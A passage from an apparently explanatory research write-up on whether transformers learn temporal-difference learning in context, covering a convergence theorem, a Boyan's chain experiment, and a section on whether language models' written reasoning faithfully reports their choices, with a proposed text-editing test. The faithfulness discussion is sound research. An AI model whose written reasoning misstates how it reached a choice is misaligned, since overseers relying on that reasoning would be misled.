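Here $\mathcal L$ measures how far the coefficients are from satisfying the TD equations, $\alpha$ is the step size, $c$ is a constant, and $\mu$ depends on the features and the environment. More steps can't reduce the term $\varepsilon^2$, which comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for a record of $n$ transitions.

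Suppose there are two states, each equally likely to lead to itself or the other, with one-hot features and a discount of 0.5. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the first term shrinks by 12.5% per step and takes 35 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. With unlimited data, the actual error would fall that far in about nine steps. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, sufficiently varied features, a long enough record and a process that keeps revisiting all its states.

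The pretraining theorem shows that the TD weights reach the lowest possible loss as the number of generated steps goes to infinity. It fixes most of the other weights in advance and uses records from a single environment, so it doesn't explain why varied tasks would favour TD. It also doesn't show that training finds these weights. The experiment is more informative on both points. It trained every weight on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with 16 generated steps each, and the average over ten runs closely matched the construction.

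The network feeds its generated "thoughts" back into its input as exact vectors, whereas a language model has to generate words. It could write out a table of values, but for the 81 cells of Dark Room each sweep might take hundreds of tokens, and one wrong number would affect later updates. The theorem therefore shows how intermediate steps could extend in-context learning, but not that language models run TD when they reason.

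### Does written reasoning report the computation?

In the TD construction, the generated vectors are an accurate report of the computation, since each one is the estimate that the next update uses. Written reasoning in a language model is not guaranteed to be accurate in this way, because the model can still attend to the original record while it answers, so its choice may depend on something that isn't in the text.

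Mixed evidence suggests that writing a thought before answering changes how models use past attempts. When Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B write a short thought first, it reproduced the best attempt in 5.7% of its programs and the worst in 1.3%. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. The log-probabilities didn't show the same improvement. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering, but true scores beat both alternatives in only 4 of their 120 cases, though these comparisons have the same problem of likely ties.

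In Guiomar and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning effort made models much better at using the evidence they had gathered. This suggests that reasoning helps to determine the choice, but neither study tested whether the reasoning text describes how the model made the choice. A model that writes that one arm has the higher average might choose it for that reason, or it might just be repeating its last choice.

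Editing the text could show whether a model's choice depends on the averages it writes, the record of past rewards, or both. Suppose arm A has given a reward on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2, and the model writes that their averages are 60% and 50% before choosing A. Researchers could change the written 60% to 30%, remove the record of pulls and let the model continue. If it switches to B, the written average can determine the choice. They could then restore the record and keep the edit. If the model goes back to A, it is still using the record directly, and the written reasoning is at most a partial account of its choice.
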